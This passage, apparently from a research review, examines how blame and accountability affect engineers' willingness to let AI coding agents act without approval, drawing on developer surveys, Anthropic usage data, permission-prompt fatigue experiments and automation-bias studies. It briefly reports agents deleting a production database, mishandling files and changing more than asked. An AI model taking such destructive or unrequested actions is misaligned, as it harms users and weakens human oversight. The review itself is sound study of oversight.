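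Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's study of Kentucky bail decisions, which found that a lenient algorithmic recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if things go wrong. They may also have found the recommendation persuasive. If Albright is right, the judges expected a protection from blame that Ozer and colleagues' respondents did not give. An engineer's choice similarly depends on the blame they expect, which may be quite different from how their manager would actually respond.

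The mock jurors in Bernstein and colleagues' radiology study, by contrast, did penalize radiologists for disagreeing with an AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports results from more than 1,300 participants. In the version about a missed brain bleed, 56% sided against the radiologist when no AI was involved, half when the AI also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI found it.

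If managers judged as these jurors did, an engineer would have a reason to defer to an AI reviewer's warning about a change, even when the engineer thought the warning was wrong. When jurors learned how often the AI's all-clear was wrong, the share siding against a radiologist who had agreed with it fell from half to one-third. A team that published its AI reviewer's error rate might therefore protect engineers who trusted the reviewer. However, the jurors were judging malpractice, and a manager deciding on a bonus may use other standards.

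### Defensive decisions in organizations

A defensive decision protects the person making it from blame, although another option would serve the organization better. Keeping a nearly useless review to avoid blame is an example. In *C. Y. A.*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions of the past year had been at least partly defensive. The average was 2.5. Four in five managers reported at least one, and 17% reported five or more.

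The researchers also measured how each manager's team dealt with failure, using statements such as "the first thing to do is to search for the person who is responsible." Managers in teams with a more constructive approach reported fewer defensive decisions (a correlation of −0.31). Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring blame inside a workplace, but both measures came from the same questionnaire, and a manager who feels threatened may exaggerate both the team's blaming and their own defensive decisions. The fullest model, which also included age, experience and job satisfaction, explained only about 13% of the variation in defensive decisions.

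The managers had other motives besides blame. Of the examples they gave, 35% were about avoiding conflict and 19% about giving in to pressure from superiors. Few managers mentioned legal consequences. One manager avoided a confrontation by not moving a senior colleague who was damaging the team, and parts of the service then stalled for 16 months. Similarly, an engineer might leave auto-approval on to avoid an argument with the person who set it up.

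Defensive decisions can be risky. Artinger and colleagues give the example of a fund manager who buys an overvalued investment because everyone else is buying it. If it fails, the manager shares the blame with the other buyers. An engineer who gives an agent wide access because the whole department does so has the same protection, but appears enthusiastic about autonomy.

A later experiment supports a causal link. In *Coping with uncertainty* (2025), Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues gave 315 managers in a large organization scenarios that varied psychological safety, the shared belief that a team won't punish or embarrass people for admitting mistakes. Low psychological safety led to more defensive decisions when the managers' leader also seemed inauthentic, but an authentic leader made up for the lack of safety. The researchers estimate that defensive decisions cost the organization 10.8%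 of its annual revenue in missed opportunities, which they call a first estimate. The scenarios didn't vary the penalty for a particular mistake, so they don't show what raising K would do.

### Choosing advice that is easy to defend

People who expect to have to justify a decision may choose the option that is easiest to justify. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked 410 online participants to estimate the value of a house. Some were deciding whether to sell it, while others were reporting its value on a loan application and could expect a loan officer to scrutinize the figure. The study varied accountability but did not test the effect of blame, since nothing went wrong.

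After making an estimate, each participant received a second one, 6% lower, from either an algorithm or a real estate agent, and could then revise their own. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who started at $300,000, received advice of $282,000 and settled on $288,000 would score 0.67.

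| Average weight on the algorithm's advice | Deciding whether to sell | Reporting to a lender |
|---|---|---|
| No accuracy rate given | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Told that 90% of estimates were accurate | 0.65 | 0.70 |

When participants weren't told the algorithm's accuracy rate, those who had to report to a lender relied on the algorithm more. Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted this. They suggest that an algorithm's advice is easy to defend because the algorithm seems objective. In a supplementary experiment, people whose goal was to be objective leaned more toward the algorithm. Telling participants that the algorithm was 90% accurate increased reliance only among those deciding whether to sell. The researchers think people who expect scrutiny pay more attention to the 10% of cases the algorithm gets wrong.

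The two tasks differed in more than accountability, and participants who reported to a lender felt only slightly more pressure to justify themselves (3.82 versus 3.44 on a seven-point scale). Taking advice on a number is also very different from letting an agent run commands. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that engineers who have to explain their decisions will rely less on an agent, since "the tool recommended it" may be the easiest explanation to give.

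A registered trial could separate the effect of accountability from that of the kind of task. In *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Dharanikota and Ilango (2026) plan to have about 400 people forecast product demand, most of them with help from an AI tool. The instructions make either the participant or a separate analytics team responsible for the tool's errors. A second experiment of the same size will separately test the effects of who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the tool's output. The registry lists the trial as ongoing until December 2027, and no results appear to have been published. The trial will measure how much weight participants give a forecast, but they won't have to decide whether an agent may act without asking.

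## What surveys and usage data show about granting autonomy

Developer surveys and usage records from coding agents cover the decision to let an agent act without asking, but nobody varied how much blame the developers could expect.

### The autonomy Microsoft developers would accept

Choudhuri and colleagues emailed their survey to a stratified random sample of 8,000 Microsoft developers, and 1,193 responded. They discarded incomplete and careless responses, and those from 24 developers who had never used AI, which left 860. They then dropped another 412 people whose written answers said too little to classify, such as "n/a" or "yes". The remaining 448 chose to write more about AI, so they may hold stronger views than their colleagues.

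Each developer picked the two or three categories of work that best described their job, such as development or infrastructure. They rated each task in those categories by how much it mattered, how much they identified with it, how accountable they felt for its outcome, and how demanding it was. They then answered two open questions about where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle and why.

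The researchers split these written answers by task, which gave 1,535 responses, and assigned each response the highest of the five autonomy levels that the developer would tolerate. A developer who wanted AI to fix tax bugs, but wrote that nothing should merge without their sign-off, would be at level 3. Three language models from different companies labeled the responses using a fixed set of rules, and the researchers kept a label if at least two models agreed. Two researchers also coded the answers of 67 developers by hand. Agreement between them and the models was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

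The median response was level 3, where AI produces the work and a person must approve it. Level 3 or below accounted for 74% of responses, level 4 for 10% and level 5 for 16%. About 8% of responses fell between two levels, and the researchers counted these at the lower level. Even if all of these belonged above level 3, about two-thirds of responses would still be at level 3 or below.

Short answers may also overstate how much autonomy developers want. One developer hoped for automated tests that a product manager could specify "and AI handles it", which the researchers placed at level 5. That developer may want no human check, or may not have thought to mention one.

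The amount of autonomy developers accepted depended a good deal on the kind of work. They mostly stopped at level 2 for design, planning and "meta-work", which includes mentoring, learning and talking to clients. They accepted more autonomy in testing, code review and security than in ordinary development. Many respondents saw AI in those areas as an extra safeguard that might catch what they had missed, which may explain why they accepted more autonomy even where mistakes can be serious.

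### Felt accountability at the two boundaries

The researchers expected developers to accept less autonomy on tasks they felt accountable for. They tested this separately at the action boundary, where AI moves from suggesting work to producing it, and at the decision-making boundary, where approval becomes optional. The table gives the odds ratio, with its 95% interval in brackets, for each rise of one standard deviation, which is roughly the gap between an average rating and a clearly high one.

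| Higher rating for | Crossing the action boundary | Crossing the decision-making boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability for the task | 0.82 (0.70 to 0.98) | 0.91 (0.76 to 1.09) |
| Identification with the task | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.07) | 0.78 (0.64 to 0.95) |
| Demands of the task | 0.97 (0.83 to 1.14) | 1.20 (1.05 to 1.42) |
| Experience with AI | 1.27 (1.00 to 1.61) | 1.29 (1.01 to 1.65) |
| Tolerance for risk | 1.40 (1.00 to 1.96) | 1.46 (1.03 to 2.07) |

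Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, a developer with a 60% chance of letting AI produce the work for a task has odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If that developer felt one standard deviation more accountable for the task, the odds would be 1.5 × 0.82 = 1.23, or a 55% chance. The interval gives the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. At one end of it, the 60% chance would fall to 51%, and at the other it would hardly change.

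A ratio of 1 means no difference. The interval for accountability at the decision-making boundary includes 1, so the data fit a modest drop, no change or a slight rise. Across all responses, 26% crossed that boundary. For a developer who starts at 26%, the accountability estimate of 0.91 would mean 24%. A similar increase in identification with the task would mean 22%, and a similar increase in risk tolerance would mean 34%.

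Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that accountability governs whether AI may produce work, while identity and demands govern whether it may decide. The evidence for this distinction is weaker than their wording implies. The accountability estimate at the action boundary, 0.82, lies well inside the interval at the other boundary, so accountability may matter about equally at both. The table also shows the results the researchers found most interesting out of sixteen tests, and one in twenty such tests would reach significance by chance.

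Accountability had no detectable effect on the five-level scale as a whole (coefficient −0.07, interval −0.19 to 0.05). Identification with the task had a small negative effect (−0.13), while AI experience (0.26) and tolerance for risk (0.33) had larger positive ones. The finding that developers accepted less autonomy when they were responsible for the outcome holds only for the action boundary, though Wu and colleagues summarize the study without that limit.

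Where accountability did matter, it led developers to do the work themselves, not just approve it. One wrote that AI should not "handle" any of their design work, "given that I am accountable for it", but welcomed its feedback. This developer was stricter than most of the engineers in the earlier model, who chose only between reviewing an agent's action and letting it run. Engineers who approve an agent's work answer for something they may only partly understand, because they didn't produce it themselves.

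The weak result at the decision-making boundary could also hide two opposite responses. Under the model, fear of blame would lead some engineers to keep the approval step to protect themselves and others to avoid it because it puts their name on the change. In a company with both kinds of engineers, the average effect might be close to zero even if expected blame influenced everyone. The survey can't test this because it had no question about what would happen to a developer who did or did not approve something harmful.

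Developers who identify with their work have a reason to keep control that is unrelated to penalties. One respondent did not want AI to write all the code for a design "because I enjoy coding". A manager therefore can't tell from an engineer's refusal to delegate whether the engineer is afraid of penalties. A heavy workload, however, gives developers a reason to delegate. One developer who loved coding would still accept full automation because there was "simply too much work to do".

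These measures and the type of work together explain only 7% of the variance in accepted autonomy. Adding a term for each developer raises this to 49%, so much of the variation comes from differences between developers that the survey did not capture.

### The autonomy developers report granting

Wu and colleagues asked users of coding agents how much autonomy they currently gave the agents in eleven activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). They recruited through social media, referrals and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, most because the respondent had rushed and five because the respondent admitted to being a bot. That left 203 developers in 25 countries, nearly two-thirds of them in the United States.

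More than half of respondents gave agents high autonomy (4 or 5) in testing, compared with 34% in planning and 39% in security and compliance. But answers for each activity covered the whole scale. For example, 12% supervised agents closely in testing, and 13% let them work independently in planning.

Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings (95% interval 22.7% to 32.7%), and differences between activities explained 2.1% (0.4% to 4.8%). Knowing who gave a rating therefore helps predict it much more than knowing whether it was about testing or planning. The remaining 70.3% includes random error and patterns particular to individual developers, such as trusting agents with tests but not with documentation when most people do the reverse.

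The 27.6% covers everything that stays the same for one respondent, including temperament and skill but also the tool, the employer's rules, and how the respondent's manager reacts to mistakes. A team whose members expect blame could therefore look like a group of cautious developers. The survey did not identify teams, so it can't distinguish a team's expectation of blame from individual caution.

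The small share for activities seems to conflict with the Microsoft survey, where the type of work made a large difference. Some of the gap probably comes from different task lists, since Microsoft's included mentoring and client communication. Wu and colleagues suggest another reason, that many agents set permissions for a whole session or project. A developer who wants to supervise database changes closely but let documentation changes through may have only one setting for both.

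Developers who granted agents more autonomy were also more likely to approve actions without close review in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action that the researchers tested. They were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Developers who reviewed code carefully approved actions without close review about as often as everyone else. Of all respondents, 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, and 64% often gave at least one type of approval without looking closely.

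In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. They stepped in mainly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. These developers mostly steer the work toward what they want, which protects the company from only some kinds of failure.

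### Knowing about incidents and worrying about responsibility

Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This is the opposite of what we would expect if hearing about such problems made developers more careful.

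The difference hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they had been recruited. Adjusting for use matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and click through more prompts. The adjusted odds ratio was 2.76, with an interval from 1.32 to 5.78, so the size of the difference is uncertain even though its direction is fairly clear. The comparison group had only 46 people.

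Cause and effect could run the other way, since developers who approve carelessly may have had incidents of their own. They may also have moved from checking each request to watching the agent as it works. The question about incidents included milder ones than a deleted database, such as passwords left in generated code, and did not establish whether anyone had suffered for the incident. The survey therefore covered hearing that an agent had leaked a password, but not hearing that a colleague had lost a promotion over it, from which engineers would learn about their managers rather than about agents.

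The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action. They presumably faced more blame if something went wrong, but they may also have worked under other controls, such as separate testing environments or a second reviewer, that made a single approval matter less.

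On a survey question more closely related to blame, 46% worried about being held responsible for code that they did not fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs. Half agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. The published percentages don't show how many respondents were in both groups.

Approving poorly understood code correlated weakly (0.21 to 0.24) with the strain of watching agents while doing other work, the strain of handling interruptions such as approval requests, and feeling pressure to keep up with others. One respondent complained that the AI added "so many lines of code per change" and that the team was "very pressured to use it". An engineer under that pressure can approve code even when expecting to be blamed if it fails.

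### Auto-approval and interruptions in Claude Code

Unlike surveys, usage records aren't distorted by people misremembering or flattering themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions in its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

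Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the higher rate as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

That interpretation fits the 57% in Wu and colleagues' survey who watched and intervened, but the logs are also consistent with others. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Neither reason suggests that people were mainly watching for danger. Users also can't interrupt an action they don't notice in time, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database, which took nine seconds.

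Growing trust doesn't fully explain the change with experience either. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so users who preferred auto-approval needed time to find the setting. The most experienced users were also unusually active. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026, so someone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent or had a bad accident with it may have left long before then, and a developer who quit using it after being blamed would drop out of the data rather than appear as a cautious user.

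Agents that customers built on Anthropic's models had less human involvement in complex work than in simple work. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of actions on highly complex tasks. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude classified the actions and tended to label them as involving a person when none was involved, so both percentages are probably too high.

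Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives newer figures. By then, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which can do almost anything the user can.

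These measures can't be compared directly with the February curve, because session shares and user shares count different things. A person who once clicked "don't ask again" may still have answered hundreds of other prompts. The measures do show that many developers had given standing permission for a wide range of actions, often through a rule that looks narrow.

Later logs will be even harder to interpret because the default changed. From August 14, new sessions on several of the company's paid plans started in auto mode, which replaces most approval requests with a classifier that sorts actions into safe and risky ones. Users on those plans who keep the default now grant more autonomy than they would have in July. The change came while Wu and colleagues were running their survey, and 79% of their respondents used Claude Code, so some may have been describing a mixture of both defaults.

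### Repeated prompts and declining attention

In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August the company reported 97%. The two figures may cover different users or commands, so the rise could mean little. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a developer who reads every request will still approve nearly all of them if nearly all are harmless.

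Two other findings suggest that many people do stop reading. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. A plan is written in ordinary language and describes something the user has an opinion about, but people can be swayed even when reviewing plans like these. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 50 professional analysts, who 86% of the time chose the option the researchers had told the agent to favor.

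In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier prompts.

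Anthropic published this to justify its new default, and the test differed from ordinary work because the testers were not using their own code or systems. They would have lost nothing if a command had deleted everything. An engineer who would have to explain the deletion to a manager might read more closely. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The drop over time is also less certain than the overall rate, because people who had already passed 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

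In the earlier model, review catches a fixed share of harm. If that share falls from 17% to 5% over an afternoon, a review at the end of the afternoon is worth less than a third as much to the company as one at the start, even though both take the same click and leave the same record.

Some of the fault lies with the approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, some to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often automatic approval goes well.

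Asking users for approval less often may not restore their attention. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some were asked to approve each action. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as deleting something or spending money.

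The people who set rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but the share of unrequested actions they stopped was 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then mostly agreed when the agent asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133. They may have felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the risk. Yan compared designs that differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't identify the reason. The participants were also not developers, and the emails were simulated, so their jobs were not at risk.

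### Why people say one thing and click another

Developers may sincerely want a person to approve AI's work and still approve individual commands without reading them. The Microsoft survey asked about whole tasks, such as refactoring or system design, not single commands. A developer can want to sign off on every change to the code that calculates taxes and see no point in approving each command that lists files.

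Engineers also answer surveys and approve requests at different times. An engineer answering a survey is thinking about the rare request that does damage. At work, the same engineer wants to finish and is looking at a request that resembles the last fifty, all of which were fine. Choosing "ask" takes no effort until a request arrives for review. Even less time passed between Yan's participants setting their rules and approving the requests those rules had referred back to them.

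Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they respond to permission requests. Practitioners' decisions depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. How closely they examined requests varied with trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. The researchers warn that software should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only mean that the person is tired. A tool that stopped asking after a week of approvals could therefore be giving the agent more autonomy because the user was tired.

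The practitioners' summary of what matters does not mention blame, although "consequences" could include it. An engineer might well think of a lost database and a lost bonus together, but researchers need to separate them, because an engineer who restores the database from a backup may still lose the bonus.

This divergence matters to anyone studying blame. Engineers frightened by an incident might report in a survey that they now insist on approving everything, and they might even turn the approval prompts back on. If their attention then faded as it did among Anthropic's testers, the agents would formally have less autonomy, but the engineers would catch few additional mistakes.

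### What would make developers grant more

Wu and colleagues asked respondents what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. They sorted 175 answers into four categories, and an answer could fall into more than one.

| What developers wanted | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Reliable work that fits the project | 66% |
| A view of what the agent does and why | 35% |
| Limits on what it can access or do | 34% |
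| A way to undo or contain mistakes | 19% |

In all, 59% of the answers asked for at least one of the last three. One developer would give the agent much more freedom if it could hardly cause "a large, silent failure". Another wanted to decide exactly what the agent could touch "without having to supervise every action".

Among the 90 people who answered both questions, 32% mentioned limits when asked about autonomy, but only 12% did when asked for the one thing they would fix or add. Similarly, 28% mentioned visibility in the first case and 14% in the second. People seem to want agents that work better in general, and to think about control mainly when they imagine giving agents more autonomy. Part of the difference may come from the second question asking for a single change.

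None of the four categories is a promise of leniency, such as a rule against punishing honest mistakes. But the question was about agents, so people answered with features of agents. Several of these features would also reduce blame. If an engineer can undo a bad change in a minute, there may be nothing to investigate. One respondent asked for a log that someone can review, which could show whether the engineer had checked the right things.

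The effect of blame is hard to isolate in ordinary data because a company that has had an incident will often restrict permissions, add backups and discipline someone in the same month. The backups may then reassure engineers enough to grant agents more autonomy, or the restrictions may force them to grant less, regardless of any blame. Usage logs like Anthropic's record the setting but not who would be held responsible for a mistake. They also can't show whether the setting changed because the user was afraid, a manager ordered it or a vendor changed the default.

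Felt accountability has a similar problem, because people usually feel most accountable for work that is important, hard to reverse or under their own name. Choudhuri and colleagues adjusted for how valuable and demanding each task was, but not for how much damage a mistake could do or how hard it would be to fix. An engineer may keep an agent away from the payment system because they would have to answer for a failure or because customers would lose money, and they would rate their accountability as high in either case.

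Wu and colleagues' survey data would allow a more direct comparison, because the same 203 people reported whether they worried about being held responsible, how much autonomy they granted and which actions they approved without close review. The published analysis does not relate the worry to either of the other two. Even a clear correlation would be hard to interpret, since an engineer who has spent months approving code they don't understand has good reason to worry about being held responsible for it.

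## Whether being held accountable makes people check automation

Having a person in the loop protects a system only if that person checks what the agent does. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, many developers often approved actions without looking closely, but the survey could not show whether they would have looked harder if they had expected to explain themselves afterwards. Experimenters can test this by telling only some participants that they will have to answer for their work. Several of these experiments use simulated flights or similar monitoring tasks. They measure the effect of expecting to be held accountable, not the effect of being blamed for a real loss.

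### Errors that come with an automated aid

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because an automated aid did not flag it. In a commission error, the person follows the aid when it is wrong. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, measured both in a simulated flight task with 80 students.

Each student flew eight short flights, steering with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six others, so it was right 88% of the time. Skitka had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never failed.

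| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, the students gave about eleven more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve it got wrong, so their overall performance improved. That tradeoff is good if all mistakes are equally serious, but it may be bad for a company whose agent prevents many small bugs and occasionally deletes a database.

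On average, the students thought the aid had announced about 81% of events, when it had announced 94%, so exaggerated faith in it does not explain their errors. They also had the correct information on the same screen. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66). They answered that question after the flights, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves, but the result is a reason to think that making people feel responsible could help.

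Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 other students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they *must* verify the aid's directives, not just that they could, and some saw the word "Verify" beside every directive. Neither measure detectably reduced errors, nor did having a second crew member. The only remedy that helped was explaining the two kinds of error in advance. Students who had this training followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary instructions, but missed just as many unannounced events.

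Software teams use measures similar to the ones that failed, such as a second approver or a policy that reviewers must check an agent's work. In Skitka's study, the second crew member also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, much as a second reviewer has other work to do.

### Telling people that they will have to answer

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, searched for published experiments on accountability in people's work with automation and found only two, including this one.

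*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) is the other study. 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Among students who weren't held accountable, those with the less reliable aid made more errors. Among those who were, they didn't. This suggests that accountability made students check a poor aid more carefully. However, each of the four combinations of aid and accountability had only about 13 students, if the groups were equal.

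A 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues had a less encouraging result. Professional pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make the same two kinds of error, and making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data. Conscientious pilots may both check more and feel more accountable, so the pattern doesn't show that managers can get people to check more by holding them accountable.

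Professional pilots are already accountable for their flights, so an experimenter's request for an explanation may add little accountability. Most engineers who approve an agent's changes already have their names on the approvals, which makes them more like the pilots than the students in this respect.

When the pilots explained their decisions, they also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. An engineer could similarly report, sincerely but wrongly, that the tests had passed before they approved the tax fix. Anyone using such an account to judge whether the engineer was careful needs a record to check it against.

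Wilkins added an experiment in which nobody in authority was present, which is closer to an engineer working alone. Forty people played a game that involved sharing resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. Expecting an interview changed how much the players shared and what each side scored, but it did not significantly change the combined score or how prepared the players felt to justify their decisions. Players who thought nobody was collecting data may also have taken the game less seriously, so accountability alone may not explain the differences.

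### Paying people to find the AI's mistakes

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) report a larger experiment that tested money as a motive. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and asked them to judge whether each figure was right. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted the errors. Half of the workers could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

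The bonus did not improve accuracy. It tested the assumption that people miss errors because they have too little reason to look for them, but it did not test accountability, since nobody had to explain an answer. Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers may already have been trying their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed too hard to earn. The design of the reward may also matter, since redesigned incentives reduced overreliance on an AI's advice in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 people.

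Beck and colleagues also varied how much effort it took to object. Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, and this group marked fewer figures than the others did. They missed more real errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy did not fall. Objecting also takes more effort than approving in code review, because an engineer can approve a change with one click but usually has to explain a rejection. A team that wants reviewers to object more often could make it easier to do so before trying to make them more afraid to approve changes.

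The workers' attitudes mattered more than the bonus. Among the 1,230 who had completed a survey a week earlier, those who were skeptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate than those who liked it.

### Conditions under which accountability helps

In research on ordinary human judgment, accountability has a mixed record. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed when it reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. According to Wilkins's summary of the findings, accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and do not know what their audience thinks. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." He also said that for accountability to help, people must respect the audience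 and must not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

The ways people cope with having to answer to someone help explain these conditions. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested a model with three strategies. People who know what their audience wants tend to go along with it, since that takes little effort. People who don't know are more likely to look for weaknesses in their own reasoning before someone else does. People who have already committed themselves look for reasons why they were right.

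An engineer at the shop usually knows what the manager wants. Before the tax outage, the manager probably wanted finished work, and the easiest way to provide it was to approve the agent's changes. A week after the outage, the manager wanted caution, so it was easiest to reject the changes or switch the agent off. The engineer could do any of these without reading a diff. Blame after an incident can therefore change how much autonomy engineers grant without making them any better at telling good changes from bad ones.

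Timing is a problem too. When a manager demands an explanation for last Friday's approval, the engineer can no longer change the decision, which encourages them to defend it. A respected colleague who picks a few of next week's approvals and asks what the engineer checked, without hinting at a preferred answer, would come closer to Tetlock's conditions. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests this with coding agents.

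### Answering for the process or for the result

People can be held accountable for their results (outcome accountability) or for how they reached them (process accountability). Many researchers have preferred process accountability, because people who fear a bad result may become anxious or stick with a failing choice. In one forecasting tournament, however, outcome accountability worked better.

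Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, followed 1,850 people for ten months as they estimated the probability of world events, such as a North Korean missile test before a given date. Everyone had the same training before the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three accountability systems. One group was accountable only for accuracy. Another was accountable for its process. Half of its score depended on activity, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they cited, and half on how useful other forecasters found their written reasoning. A hybrid group was accountable equally for accuracy and process.

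The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score,

B = Σ (f − o)²,

where f is the probability a forecaster gave to each possible answer and o is 1 for the answer that turned out to be right and 0 for the others. Someone who gave 75% to the right answer of a two-answer question would score (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2.

When Chang and colleagues averaged each group's forecasts, the outcome group scored 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the process group 0.330, with lower scores being more accurate. On two-answer questions, always giving the right answer a 63% probability would earn about the outcome group's score, and always giving it 59% would earn about the process group's. However, the process group's written explanations did more to improve other people's forecasts.

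A separate comparison seems to show a much larger benefit from having any accountability (0.282 for outcome accountability against 0.411 for none). But Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups were poorly matched, and the group without accountability also received no feedback on its forecasts.

Other experiments also don't show that one kind of accountability is better in general. de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability in fairly simple tasks, but not in more complex ones. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) stated their result in their title, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*.

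The tournament is weak evidence for judging engineers by outages. Its forecasters had up to 137 questions and received an accuracy score about three times a month, whether they had done well or badly. An engineer who approves agents' actions gets much less feedback. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, as in the earlier model, and ten engineers each approve 300 actions without reading them. On average, about seven of the ten would approve nothing harmful (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). A manager who looks only at outages would treat those seven as careful and the other three as careless, although none of the ten read what they approved.

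Process accountability avoids that mistake only if managers can see more of the process than a click on "approve". Comment counts, which resemble the activity half of the tournament's process score, are easy to inflate. It would be more promising to copy the other half of the score. The shop could ask a reviewer to write two sentences on what they checked in the tax fix, and another engineer could judge whether they checked the right things. This takes time, so it would suit changes to tax calculations better than commands that list files.

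Another weakness of process accountability, according to Chang and colleagues, is that people can follow standard practice and then use it as an excuse. In the model, an engineer does this by keeping a nearly useless review because having approved reduces the blame.

### Effort and understanding

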